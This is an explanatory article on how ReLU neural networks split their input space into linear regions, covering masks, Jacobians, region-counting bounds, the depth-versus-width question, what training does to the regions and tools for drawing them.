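# Local linearity and piecewise-linear structure in neural networks, and how far they explain what deep models do

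## What does it mean for a neural network to be linear in pieces?

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another, such as the pixels of a photograph into scores for a set of labels, or a noisy image into a cleaner one. Most of the arithmetic in each layer of the network is linear: the layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. Simple nonlinear steps separate these linear ones. A very common choice for the nonlinear step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, whose graph is two straight lines joined at a corner. The input space of a ReLU network likewise divides into regions, and on each region the network is exactly a linear function plus a constant.

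Researchers have used this fact in two ways. Some count the regions, and as Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) recount in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, that number has become a standard measure of how complicated a function a network can represent. Others try to explain what a trained network does to a particular input by writing down the linear function that applies there. Linear functions are well understood, but a network may have an enormous number of linear pieces, and its behaviour over all inputs may not be predictable from any one of them. How useful this approach is depends partly on what "linear" means in each case, and the literature uses the word for several different things.

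### From layers to masks

A map f from vectors (lists of numbers) to vectors is linear if f(u + v) = f(u) + f(v) and f(cu) = c f(u) for all vectors u and v and every number c. Any such map amounts to multiplication by a matrix A, a table of numbers in which each row holds the weights for one output. An affine map adds a constant vector, so that x goes to Ax + b. (The y = 3x + 2 of school algebra, which everyone calls linear, is affine in this vocabulary. The "linear" in "piecewise linear" usually means affine too.) One property of affine maps matters for everything below: applying one after another gives a third affine map, because

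A2(A1x + b1) + b2 = A2A1x + (A2b1 + b2).

A stack of affine layers, however tall, can therefore do no more than a single one.

ReLU is the function max(0, z), which passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero. A layer with weights W and constants b (its biases) first computes z = Wx + b, which has one entry per unit, and then applies ReLU to each entry. A unit is on when its entry is positive and off otherwise. The activation pattern for a given input is the record of which units are on and which are off.

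For any one input, though, ReLU does nothing more than multiply each entry of z by 1 or by 0. Put these ones and zeros on the diagonal of a matrix D, the mask, and ReLU(z) = Dz. For a network with one hidden layer, meaning one layer of ReLUs between input and output, this gives

f(x) = W2 D(W1x + b1) + b2 = (W2 D W1)x + (W2 D b1 + b2) = A_x x + b_x.

The same substitution works at any depth, without approximation. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives the general formula, in which A_x is the product of all the weight matrices with a mask between each one and the next, and b_x is the sum of every layer's biases, each multiplied by the masks and weights that come after it. *Robust and Interpretable Blind Image Denoising via Bias-Free Convolutional Neural Networks* (Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues,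 2019) uses the same decomposition and calls b_x the net bias. The subscript x is there because the masks depend on the input, but they depend on it only through the activation pattern, so all inputs with the same pattern get the same affine map.

Inside a region, the matrix A_x is the network's Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes as input j changes and the other inputs stay fixed. For an affine map, these rates are constant and equal the entries of its matrix. Standard software computes Jacobians automatically, so nobody has to keep track of masks to find A_x. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues, 2020) points out that the Jacobian at a point and the network's value there determine the affine map for the whole surrounding region. The net bias is f(x) − A_x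 x.

A Jacobian with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs has a million entries, too many to read one by one. The usual summary is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a set of input directions, matching output directions, and a gain for each pair, called the singular value. Multiplying a vector by the matrix amounts to finding how much of the vector lies along each input direction, scaling that amount by the gain, and adding up the output directions in the resulting amounts. If most of the gains are close to zero, most input directions have little effect on the output.

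### A network with four pieces

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, two hidden units and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

y = 2h1 − h2 + 0.5

Each hidden unit is on or off, so there are four activation patterns, and each of them occurs somewhere in the plane. Suppose both units are on. Then y = 2(x1 + x2 − 1) − (x1 − x2) + 0.5, which comes to x1 + 3x2 − 1.5. Switching off h1, h2 or both removes the corresponding terms:

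| h1 | h2 | Region | Affine map |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 > x2 | y = x1 + 3x2 − 1.5 |
| on | off | x1 + x2 > 1 and x1 ≤ x2 | y = 2x1 + 2x2 − 1.5 |
| off | on | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 > x2 | y = −x1 + x2 + 0.5 |
| off | off | x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and x1 ≤ x2 | y = 0.5 |

At the input (1, 0.5), both units receive 0.5, so both are on. The network computes y = 2(0.5) − 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which matches the first row of the table, 1 + 1.5 − 1.5 = 1. At (0.2, 0.5), both units receive −0.3, so both are off and y = 0.5.

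The unit h2 switches between on and off at the line x1 = x2. At a point on this line where x1 = x2 = t and h1 is on, the map on one side gives t + 3t − 1.5 and the map on the other gives 2t + 2t − 1.5, both equal to 4t − 1.5. Where h1 is off, both maps give 0.5. The pieces therefore meet without a jump, but the slopes change. In the upper part of the plane, the Jacobian changes from (1, 3) to (2, 2) across the line.

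The two pieces agree on the border where a unit switches because the unit's input there is exactly zero, and zero times 1 is the same as zero times 0. The mask can therefore flip without changing the output. The same holds in a ReLU network of any size, so no such network can reproduce a function whose pieces fail to line up at their boundary. Jane Street, a trading firm whose engineers have published drawings of these surfaces, shows an example with two flat pieces.

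The table also determines the shape of the regions. Each hidden unit contributes one inequality, such as x1 + x2 > 1, which picks out a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a line (or, with more inputs, of a flat surface called a hyperplane). A region is the overlap of these half-spaces, one for each hidden unit. It is convex because if two inputs satisfy all the inequalities, so does every input on the segment between them. Mathematicians call an overlap of finitely many half-spaces a polyhedron, and a polytope if it is bounded. Machine-learning researchers use "polytope" for both, including unbounded wedges like the four here.

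In this small network, the linear map at an input is guaranteed to be exact only up to the nearest border. At (1, 0.5) the Jacobian is (1, 3). Only the component of a small change along (1, 3) affects y, with a gain of √10, or about 3.2, so a small step along (3, −1) leaves y unchanged. The nearest border is about 0.35 away, and the map is exact for any smaller change. At (0.2, 0.5) the Jacobian is (0, 0), so neither input matters for changes of up to about 0.21. Yet raising x2 from 0.5 to 1 raises y from 0.5 to 0.9, which can't be predicted from the map at (0.2, 0.5).

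### What depth adds

Each unit in the first hidden layer switches on or off along a hyperplane, which is a straight line when there are two inputs. A unit in the second layer receives the outputs of the first, so its border is straight within each first-layer region but can bend where it crosses into another. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call these borders bent hyperplanes. Stargalla and colleagues give an example with two hidden layers of three units and no biases, which computes max(−x2, min(0, −x1)). One of its second-layer units receives −ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2). The last two terms add up to x2, so the unit is on wherever x2 exceeds ReLU(x1). Its border is the graph of ReLU, which is flat for negative x1 and rises at 45 degrees for positive x1. The border bends at x1 = 0, where a first-layer unit switches.

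The regions stay convex despite the kink, because the first-layer border passes through it and cuts the region there. Once the first-layer masks are fixed, the inputs to the second layer are affine functions of x, so their signs again define half-spaces. The same argument applies to each later layer.

Defining a region by its activation pattern can give a different result from defining it by its affine map. The network just described computes −x2 throughout a wedge of 225 degrees, which is not convex. Most of that wedge consists of three convex regions with different activation patterns but the same affine map. Hanin and Rolnick therefore separate activation regions, which are always convex, from linear regions, which are connected sets of inputs with one affine map and may consist of several activation regions. They say that much of the literature conflates the two, and Stargalla and colleagues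 find six non-equivalent definitions of "linear region" in use. Hanin and Rolnick also prove that, for most weights, most activation regions have different gradients, so the difference is usually slight and matters mainly when counting regions.

There are finitely many regions, all convex, so a ray from the origin must eventually enter a last region and stay there. From that point on, every output changes at a constant rate along the ray. Hein and colleagues apply this to classifiers that use softmax, which turns the scores for each class into probabilities that depend on the gaps between scores. Along almost every direction, the gaps grow without limit and the probability of one class approaches 1, however little the input resembles the training data. Their theorem requires an unbounded input space and the mild condition that no two classes have identical rows in a region's matrix. Images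 with pixel values between 0 and 1 form a bounded space, so for them the theorem is suggestive at most.

### Removing the constants

Removing the −1 and the 0.5 from the four-region network leaves h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and y = 2h1 − h2. The affine maps lose their constants and become x1 + 3x2, 2x1 + 2x2, −x1 + x2 and 0. Both borders now pass through the origin and divide the plane into four quarter-planes that meet there.

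In general, when a network has no biases, every inequality that defines a region compares a linear function of x with zero, so multiplying x by a positive number does not change whether the inequality holds. A region that contains a point therefore contains the ray from the origin through that point, which makes the region a cone. *Deep Representation with ReLU Neural Networks* (2019) states as a corollary that a network is affine on convex polytopes if it has biases and linear on convex cones if it does not.

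Such a network is also homogeneous of order 1, meaning that f(αx) = αf(x) for every positive α. Mohan and colleagues prove this in one line. Scaling by a positive α changes no signs, so ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z), and the factor α passes through every layer to the output. Skip connections, which add or append an earlier layer's values to a later one's, preserve homogeneity because they are linear. In the example, the bias-free network gives 2.5 at (1, 0.5) and 5 at (2, 1). The original network gives 1 and 3.5, even though both points lie in the same region, because its net bias of −1.5 does not scale with the input.

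Without biases, b_x is zero everywhere, so f(x) = A_x x. The Jacobian at an input, multiplied by that input, therefore gives the whole output. This is why people who use the Jacobian to interpret a network often remove the biases. Doing so makes the network less flexible, since f(0) must be 0 and every border between linear regions must pass through the origin.

A bias-free network is linear on each cone but not additive across cones, so Mohan and colleagues go too far when they at one point call it "strictly linear". The bias-free example gives 1 at (1, 0) and 0 at (−1, 0), so a linear function would give 1 at their sum, the origin, but the network gives 0.

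### Three things called "locally linear"

In work on ReLU networks, "locally linear" means that the network exactly equals a single affine map throughout a region. For example, the function |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has the map "multiply by 1" at x = 3, which is correct for every positive input and wrong for every negative one. The definition guarantees no minimum size for a region, which can be so small that any interesting change to the input leaves it. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) addresses this problem with methods for finding the neighbourhoods where a network's gradient is constant and enlarging them through training.

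A weaker claim is that one affine map approximates the function well over some range. Near x = 1, the function x² is close to 1 + 2d, where d = x − 1, and the error is d². The approximation gives 1.2 instead of 1.21 at d = 0.1, and 3 instead of 4 at d = 1. Every smooth function is approximately affine over a small enough range, so the claim is informative only if it specifies a range and a tolerance. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (2024) describes language models as linear in this sense because shifting the activation of one internal unit changes the output probabilities roughly in proportion, with a worse fit for larger shifts. *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing* (2024) also claims approximate linearity, for the map from a noisy image to the average clean image that an ideal denoiser would return.

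Whether a function is exactly affine on a region is independent of how well an affine map approximates it over a range. A ReLU network that approximates a gentle curve with a thousand short segments is exactly affine only on tiny regions, yet one affine map may approximate it well across fifty of them. The function x² is not exactly affine on any interval, though an affine map can approximate it closely over a short one.

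In the third usage, which needs the most care, a matrix A(x) satisfies f(x) = A(x)x at one input but need not describe f at any other. For example, x³ can be written as x² times x. At x = 2 the factor x² is 4, which gives the correct value, 8. If the factor stays at 4 while x moves to 2.1, the result is 8.4, but the true value is about 9.26. The factor gives the wrong response even to very small changes in x, because the slope of x³ at 2 is 12, not 4.

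A pointwise formula of this kind always exists. For any function f and any nonzero x, take the matrix that sends x to f(x) and every direction perpendicular to x to zero. The formula's existence is therefore no evidence about the function, and only the way the matrix is chosen can be of interest. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) similarly argues that models of the form θ(x)ᵀx, where a deep network supplies the coefficients θ(x), are no more interpretable than any other deep network without further constraints. It proposes requiring that nearby inputs get similar coefficients. Bias-free ReLU networks meet that requirement inside each cone, where A(x) is the Jacobian and stays constant. But the Jacobian can jump at the borders between cones, so two inputs on opposite sides may get quite different coefficients however close they are.

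The linear representation hypothesis, which *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) by Lee, Canby and colleagues reviews, is a separate claim. It holds that a network stores concepts as directions in the space of its internal activations, whatever the shape of the function from input to output. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) describes another kind of linearity. It finds that during training, the outputs of a sufficiently wide network are linear in the updates to its weights, though usually not in its inputs.

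### Which components have straight pieces

Several components besides ReLU keep a network piecewise linear. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative values by a small slope instead of by zero, so its masks contain that slope where ReLU's have a 0, and the rest of the derivation is the same. (Jane Street used a slope of 0.02 for its drawings because small ReLU networks easily get stuck in training.) A convolution, which slides one small set of weights across an image, is linear, and so is average pooling, which replaces a patch of values with their mean. Max-pooling keeps the largest value in a patch. For two values, this is max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), and for more, the mask marks the largest value. These components cover a large share of the image networks of the 2010s.

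Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, mostly use other activation functions, such as Swish and GELU. Swish multiplies its input by a sigmoid, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1, and GELU uses a slightly different curve. Both look like a ReLU with the corner rounded off, but neither has a straight stretch anywhere. Swish is also not homogeneous, because doubling its input from 1 to 2 more than doubles its output, from about 0.73 to about 1.76. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, classes it among the homogeneous functions of order 1, but this is right only if the sigmoid factor is held fixed while the input changes.

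Softmax attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different positions in a text, takes a weighted average of vectors, and it computes both the vectors and the weights from the input. The result is a product of two things that vary together, with exponentials in one of them. Normalisation layers divide a vector by a measure of its own spread, so that doubling the input leaves the output as it was. (Batch normalisation in a finished network is an exception. It normally divides by a stored number, and that is an affine operation.)

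A network with these components generally has no region, however small, where a single affine map is exact. Golden gets a matrix from such a model by holding the gates, attention weights and normalisation factors at their values for one input. The matrix reproduces the output at that input, to within rounding error, but not in its neighbourhood, so "locally linear" in the title means linear at a point.

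## How many linear pieces can a network have, and how many does it have?

The small network with two hidden units had four pieces, one for each activation pattern. A network with N hidden units has 2^N conceivable patterns, so it has at most 2^N activation regions, or about a billion for 30 units. Geometry rules out most of those patterns when the input has few dimensions, and the weights networks have in practice rule out most of the rest.

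### Cutting a plane with lines

With one hidden layer, each of the n units defines a hyperplane, and the network has at most as many linear pieces as there are regions into which these hyperplanes cut the input space. With two inputs, the hyperplanes are lines. A new line crosses each of the k existing lines at most once, so the crossings divide it into at most k + 1 stretches, each of which cuts one existing region in two. Starting from a single region, n lines therefore make at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + n) = 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions. For 30 units, the maximum is 1 + 30 + 435 = 466.

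With d inputs the maximum is

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, take this formula from the mathematician Zaslavsky and note that hyperplanes reach the maximum exactly when they are in general position. For lines in a plane, that means no two are parallel and no three meet at a point. Random weights and biases almost always satisfy this, so nearly all one-layer networks of a given size have the same number of activation regions. Removing the biases is one way to break the condition. Thirty lines through the origin make only 60 wedges.

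When n is much larger than d, the sum is close to n^d/d!. When n is no larger than d, the sum equals 2^n and a single layer can already realise every activation pattern, so depth can't raise the maximum. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam (2017) find in *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* that a deep network can have more regions than every shallow one with the same number of units only if it has more units than input dimensions.

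### Folding the input

Montúfar and colleagues use early layers to fold the input space, which produces more regions from the same number of units. The function |x|, which two units can compute, folds a line at zero, so that x and −x land on the same point. Applying it to both coordinates folds a plane into one quarter, so that four inputs land on each point. A border that the next layer creates in that quarter then appears four times in the original plane, in mirror image.

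More units make more folds. The sum

ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 1) + 2ReLU(x − 2) − …

rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0, rises again, and so on. With p units it lays p intervals of length 1 on top of one another. A layer with n units and d inputs can assign n/d of them to each coordinate (rounding down), which stacks (n/d)^d cubes into one. The next layer can fold that cube again in the same way, since it absorbs the sum into its own weights. The last hidden layer doesn't fold, but cuts the cube into as many pieces as it can.

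A network with two inputs and three layers of 10 units can be built so that its first layer uses five units for each coordinate to map 25 small squares onto the same square. The second layer does the same, which makes 625 small squares. The last layer cuts the shared square with 10 lines into 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 pieces, and each piece corresponds to a separate region in each of the 625 small squares, so the network has at least 625 × 56 = 35,000 linear regions. A network of this size can have at most 56³ = 175,616, because each layer can cut any existing region with at most 10 lines, and therefore into at most 56 pieces. Serra and colleagues tighten both general bounds and make them exact for networks with one input.

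Comparing networks with the same number of units favours the deep one, because a network with three layers of 10 has 261 weights and biases, while one with a single layer of 30 has 121. A single-layer network with 261 parameters would have 65 units and at most 2,146 regions, still far fewer than 35,000. Montúfar and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of inputs, the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with the number of layers, but only polynomially with the number of units in a single layer.

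### A sawtooth from twenty units

The simplest example of this growth has one input. Let

T(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 1/2).

Between 0 and 1, the graph of T is a tent that rises from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. T(x) covers the interval from 0 to 1 twice, once going up and once coming down, so the graph of T(T(x)) is two tents side by side. Each further application of T doubles the number of linear pieces. Applying T ten times gives 1,024 pieces, using a network with ten layers of two units each.

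A unit in a single hidden layer can bend a function of one variable only once, so a shallow network needs at least 1,023 units to match those 1,024 pieces. Allowing an error of less than 1/2 at every point doesn't lower that number. The sawtooth alternates between 0 and 1 at 1,025 points, so any function that stays this close to it must cross the level 1/2 at least 1,024 times. An affine piece can cross that level at most once, so the approximation also needs at least 1,024 pieces, and therefore at least 1,023 units.

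Matus Telgarsky introduced a sawtooth network in 2015. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) describes his version as making 2^n teeth from 3n + 4 units. *Expressivity Saturation* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves, by following the cuts from layer to layer, that a ReLU network with layer widths n1, n2, … has at most (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1)… pieces along any straight line through the input space. For ten layers of two units, the limit is 59,049 pieces, well above the number in the sawtooth.

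### Every continuous piecewise-linear function is a ReLU network

ReLU networks compute continuous piecewise-linear functions. Stargalla and colleagues note in their survey of earlier work that Arora and others proved the converse in 2018, showing that every continuous function with finitely many affine pieces can be computed by a ReLU network. For d inputs, the construction needs at most log2(d + 1) hidden layers, rounded up. It writes the function as a weighted sum of maxima, each over at most d + 1 affine functions. One layer can find the larger number in each of many pairs, so finding the maximum of d + 1 numbers takes as many layers as a knockout tournament takes rounds. The construction uses at most two hidden layers for two inputs and ten for 784, though the layers may have to be very wide.

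Haase, Hertrich and Loho proved in 2023 that a network needs that much depth if all its weights are integers. Without that restriction, Bakaev and colleagues showed in 2025 that two hidden layers can find the maximum of five numbers, where a tournament takes three. Their construction reduces the depth known to be sufficient to roughly a logarithm to base 3. Averkov, Hojny and Merkert (2025) proved a nearly matching lower bound for weights that are decimal fractions, but none of these results establishes the minimum depth for unrestricted weights.

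### The average network

The folding network and the sawtooth both have carefully chosen weights. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick instead study networks whose weights and biases are random, as they are before training. They prove that the average number of pieces along a line segment is proportional to the number of units and the length of the segment.

Their second paper of that year, on activation patterns, extends the result to more dimensions. Inside any sufficiently large cube of a d-dimensional input space, the average number of activation regions per unit of volume is at most (TN)^d/d!, where N is the number of units (at least d) and T is a constant. Depth affects this bound only through T. Hanin and Rolnick also argue heuristically, without a proof, that the average number of regions in the whole input space is about N^d/d!. For two inputs and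 30 units, this gives 450 regions, however the units are divided into layers. That is nearly the maximum for one layer and about an eightieth of what folding can achieve with three layers.

The theorem assumes a feed-forward network with one output and no shared weights, which excludes convolutional networks (Hanin and Rolnick expect a similar result there but haven't checked the details). The weights must come from a distribution with a density, and the biases must have a density even when all the other parameters are known, which rules out exact coincidences between borders. Two further assumptions determine the size of T. The size of the gradient of each unit's incoming signal must have a bounded mean and bounded higher moments at every input, and the biases must not cluster too tightly around any value. Wide networks with standard random weights meet the gradient condition, but they aren't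 guaranteed to meet it after training. The theorem doesn't cover networks whose biases are all zero, though Hanin and Rolnick argue separately that these have fewer regions.

These last two assumptions also explain why extreme counts are rare. With one input, a unit creates a border wherever its incoming signal crosses its threshold. To create many borders, the signal must swing back and forth across the threshold, which requires either steep slopes or a threshold placed precisely within small swings. In the sawtooth network, the signal that reaches the tenth layer has steep slopes of ±512 and crosses the threshold of 1/2 at 512 points. With random weights of ordinary size, a unit's signal crosses its threshold only a few times, whether the unit is in the first layer or the tenth. Each unit then adds a similar number of pieces on average, so the count grows with the number of units instead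 of doubling at every layer.

The number of pieces depends heavily on the slopes. If we halve the output weights in T, the function becomes ReLU(x) − 2ReLU(x − 1/2), a tent with a peak of 1/2. Applying it again changes nothing, because every value is now between 0 and 1/2, and the function maps each of those values to itself. The ten-layer network therefore has only two pieces between 0 and 1, even though it has the same 20 units in the same arrangement.

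When Hanin and Rolnick added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of Telgarsky's network, most of the teeth in its sawtooth function disappeared. Montúfar and colleagues had pointed out that a small enough change to the parameters never reduces the number of regions, so networks with extreme region counts occupy a positive volume of parameter space. These observations are consistent because that volume can be so small that random parameters are very unlikely to fall within it.

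### What training does to the count

Training could in principle steer a network towards the rare weights that give many more pieces, so an average over random weights doesn't settle how many pieces a trained network has. Hanin and Rolnick tested this on MNIST, a standard set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Their networks had fewer units than inputs, so the theorem's bound for the full input space is just 2^N. The informative comparison is along lines and planes through that space.

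Along lines through the origin and a training image, the networks started with about N linear pieces, where N is the number of units. The count fell slightly early in training and then recovered. It stayed within a small constant factor of its starting value while the networks reached test accuracies of 95 to 98 percent. On planes through the origin and two training images, the count started near N²/2 and also changed little.

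Hanin and Rolnick then chose tasks that should favour a large number of regions. They replaced some of the MNIST labels with random ones, and they trained a network with three layers of 32 units, for which N²/2 is 4,608, to memorise random labels for random points in a plane. The number of regions rose somewhat as the network memorised more, but never by more than a small factor. This held across different learning rates and initial weight scales. Training failed altogether when there was too much to memorise.

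Qi and colleagues measured the gap between what a network can represent and what training finds more directly. They trained three-layer networks to reproduce functions of one variable with a known number of pieces, and counted an error of at most 0.02 everywhere as success. By their bound, 5 units might be enough for a function with 16 pieces, and even a network with a single hidden layer needs only 15. The smallest network that succeeded in at least two of three attempts had 144 units. For functions with 24 or 32 pieces, no network succeeded, although the largest had 192 units. These results apply to one training procedure, and a better one might need fewer units.

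Another approach, from Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2025), restricts the weights so that a network starts with a number of pieces exponential in its depth and keeps them during training. The method works most naturally for convex functions of one variable. It shows that gradient descent can use many pieces if the parameterisation preserves them, which it does not in ordinary training.

### Why researchers count on small slices

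Most of these counts cover a line, a plane or a small box because counting all of a network's regions is computationally hard. Stargalla and colleagues show that, for a network with one hidden layer, a computer can quickly check whether there is more than one region, but finding the exact number is #P-hard under all six definitions of a region that they compare. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. For typical weights, the formula for hyperplanes in general position gives the number immediately, so the difficulty lies in special arrangements, such as those with many hyperplanes through one point.

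With two hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one region is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Under standard complexity assumptions, no fast algorithm can estimate the count even to within an exponential factor. For three of the definitions, Stargalla and colleagues show that an exact count needs only polynomial memory, though it may take a very long time.

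These are worst-case results, and exact counting remains practical for small networks with two or three inputs. A program can start in one region, cross each of its borders, record any new region it enters, and do the same from each new region until it finds no more.

### Fewer regions on harder tasks

Qi and colleagues used this method to count every region inside a square for a three-layer network with 32 units per layer. They trained the network on random points with random labels and made the task harder by adding points. The table gives their average counts over five runs.

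| Training points | Before training | After 1,000 epochs | After 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 1,784 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 2,730 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 2,233 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,360 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 97 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 44 | 41 |

With up to 500 training points, a harder task led to more regions. Beyond that the count fell, and with 10,000 points the network ended with under 4 percent of the regions it had started with. Qi and colleagues call this decline expressivity saturation. They found a milder decline with three inputs, where the same architecture went from about 12,657 regions to 12,209 after 100 epochs (passes through the training data) on 10,000 points, and to 6,163 on 100,000.

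The network with 41 regions had also failed to learn a useful boundary between the classes. It has only about 2,200 parameters, too few in practice to memorise 10,000 random labels. The best it could do was probably to give nearly the same probabilities everywhere, and a nearly flat function needs few pieces. If so, the number of regions declined because training failed, which also fits what Hanin and Rolnick saw when their memorisation task became too large.

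The size of the effect also depends on the training method. With 5,000 points and 10,000 epochs, training ended with 452 regions in the standard set-up but 962 with plain stochastic gradient descent. Qi and colleagues count both as collapsed, although 962 is only about 16 percent below the starting value. They limit their claim to small fully connected networks and random labels, so the finding doesn't imply that a harder real task, with structure to learn, would reduce the number of regions.

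### What a count says about expressive power

The maximum number of pieces is most useful for proving that a network is too small. If a function has more pieces along some line than an architecture allows, no choice of weights will reproduce it. The sawtooth shows that this limit can also rule out good approximations, at least for functions that oscillate a lot, so depth is a real advantage for some functions.

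The bound of Montúfar and colleagues concerns how many linear pieces a deep network can have, and doesn't mean that those pieces can be chosen freely. The affine maps on 35,000 regions of a plane have 105,000 coefficients in total, and the folding network determines all of them with 261 parameters. Most of its pieces are therefore copies of one another produced by the folding. Montúfar and colleagues mention this rigidity and suggest that it may help deep networks generalise. *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (Berzal, 2026) restates the bound and concludes that depth is "fundamentally more powerful than width", which is a broader claim than the bound supports.

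The number of pieces also doesn't show how much they differ. A function with a thousand pieces whose slopes all lie between 1 and 1.01 is almost linear, while |x| is far from linear with only two. Gamba and colleagues argued in 2022 that the density of linear regions can fail to capture how nonlinear a modern network effectively is.

A network with more linear regions is not necessarily more accurate. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) counted regions on a plane through three MNIST images for networks trained in several ways. An ordinary classifier had 12,817 regions and an accuracy of 88.0 percent. Of two networks trained on images without labels, the one trained with MoCo had about twice as many regions as the one trained with SimCLR (8,731 against 4,297) but was much less accurate (66.4 percent against 83.5 percent). Muthivhi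 and van Zyl nevertheless suggest that measurements of regions can be reliable indicators of model quality.

Hanin and Rolnick reach the opposite conclusion to Berzal's. They suggest that depth may help more by making training easier than by making networks more expressive, since deep and shallow networks of equal size have similar numbers of regions on average. Their evidence shows that the exponential maximum poorly describes ordinary networks, but not that deep and shallow networks compute equally useful functions, because two networks can have the same number of regions and compute very different functions on them.

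The number of linear pieces along a line is more informative than the total number for explaining an output through the affine map at one input. Even without exponential growth, a trained network with 200 units has roughly 200 pieces along a line through the origin and an image. The affine map at that image is exact on only one of these pieces, and the number of pieces does not measure how similar the maps on the others are.

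## How does training arrange the pieces around the data?

The affine map at an input is exact only within the region containing that input. How much this matters depends on how far away the region's nearest border is and how much the map changes across it. Researchers can compute both from values and gradients inside the network, and several groups have used these measures, or approximations to them, to track the regions around training data as a network learns.

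### The distance to a border

For an input x, let z_i be the value that hidden unit i receives before its ReLU, and let g_i be the gradient of z_i with respect to the input. Within the region that contains x, z_i is an affine function with this gradient, so a step of length t changes it by at most t‖g_i‖, where ‖g_i‖ is the length of g_i. The unit switches when z_i passes zero, and the shortest step that gets it there has length

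|z_i| / ‖g_i‖.

The smallest of these numbers over all hidden units is the distance from x to the nearest border. In the network with four pieces, both units receive 0.5 at the input (1, 0.5) and both gradients have length √2, so the distance is 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.35, as found earlier.

The formula also gives the correct distance to the nearest border when deeper layers are included, even though their borders bend. The second-layer unit that is on wherever x2 exceeds ReLU(x1) has pre-activation −2.5 at the input (0.5, −2), with gradient (−1, 1), so the formula gives a distance of 1.77. The unit's border is actually 2.06 away, because it turns a corner at x1 = 0. But the smallest distance is 0.5, to the border of the first-layer unit that switches at x1 = 0. Every z_i is affine until the input reaches the nearest border, so the smallest distance is correct even if some of the larger ones are wrong.

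The distance to a border depends heavily on direction. In a space with d dimensions, a random direction has a component of only about 1/√d along any given gradient, so a border is typically about √d times as far away in a random direction as it is at its nearest point. For a 784-pixel image, that is a factor of 28.

### The size of the change

Let u_i be the rate at which the network's outputs change with the output of unit i. The Jacobian gains the outer product u_i g_iᵀ when the unit switches on and loses it when the unit switches off. In the four-piece network, h2 has gradient (1, −1) and output weight −1, so switching it off adds (1, −1) to the Jacobian. This accounts for the earlier change from (1, 3) to (2, 2).

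If the input moves a distance t past the border without crossing another, the old affine map is wrong by ‖u_i‖‖g_i‖t. This error starts at zero and may grow very slowly, so even a border close to an input can make almost no difference.

### Drawing the regions exactly

A border distance describes a single input. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) finds every region inside a polygon on a plane through the input space. Each first-layer unit whose border crosses the polygon cuts it along a straight line. The program computes where these lines meet, joins neighbouring crossings into edges, and finds the faces that the edges enclose. The second-layer borders are straight within each face, so the program cuts the faces again in the same way, and it repeats this for every remaining layer.

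For an untrained network with 8,002 inputs and one layer of 1,000 units, it found 132,569 regions in 134 seconds. For VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, it took about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions. (The VGG networks had average pooling in place of max-pooling, for simplicity.)

A slice can't show the distance to the nearest border, because a border nearly parallel to the slice may pass close to an image without crossing the slice nearby. But Humayun and colleagues suggest that one slice may be enough to estimate statistics such as the average area of a region. They drew 20 randomly oriented slices around each of five images, and the average area varied between slices less than a tenth as much as individual areas varied within a slice. This is weak support for their suggestion, because averages over many regions vary less than single regions anyway.

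*On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) leaves an efficient extension to higher-dimensional slices for future work. In *AffineLens*, Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026) instead enumerate the regions in a box covering all the input dimensions. They store each region as a list of inequalities, use linear programming (a standard method for optimising under such inequalities) to find which borders cross it, and step across each border into the next region. A trained layer of 64 units had 742 regions with two inputs and 2,149,855 with five.

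Wei and colleagues enumerate the pieces for at most five inputs, although they describe the method as suitable for high-dimensional spaces. In the worst case, the computation for L layers of n units and d inputs grows roughly like n^(dL+1), which rules out whole images. For image classifiers, they also use two-dimensional views.

### Borders leave the training data

Humayun and colleagues used SplineCam to follow an eight-layer convolutional network as it learned to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They drew slices around 25 training images, 25 test images and five random points. Over 100 epochs, the regions around the real images shrank on average and ended up smaller than those around the random points. In fully connected networks trained on MNIST for 50 epochs, the regions near the data first grew and then slowly shrank.

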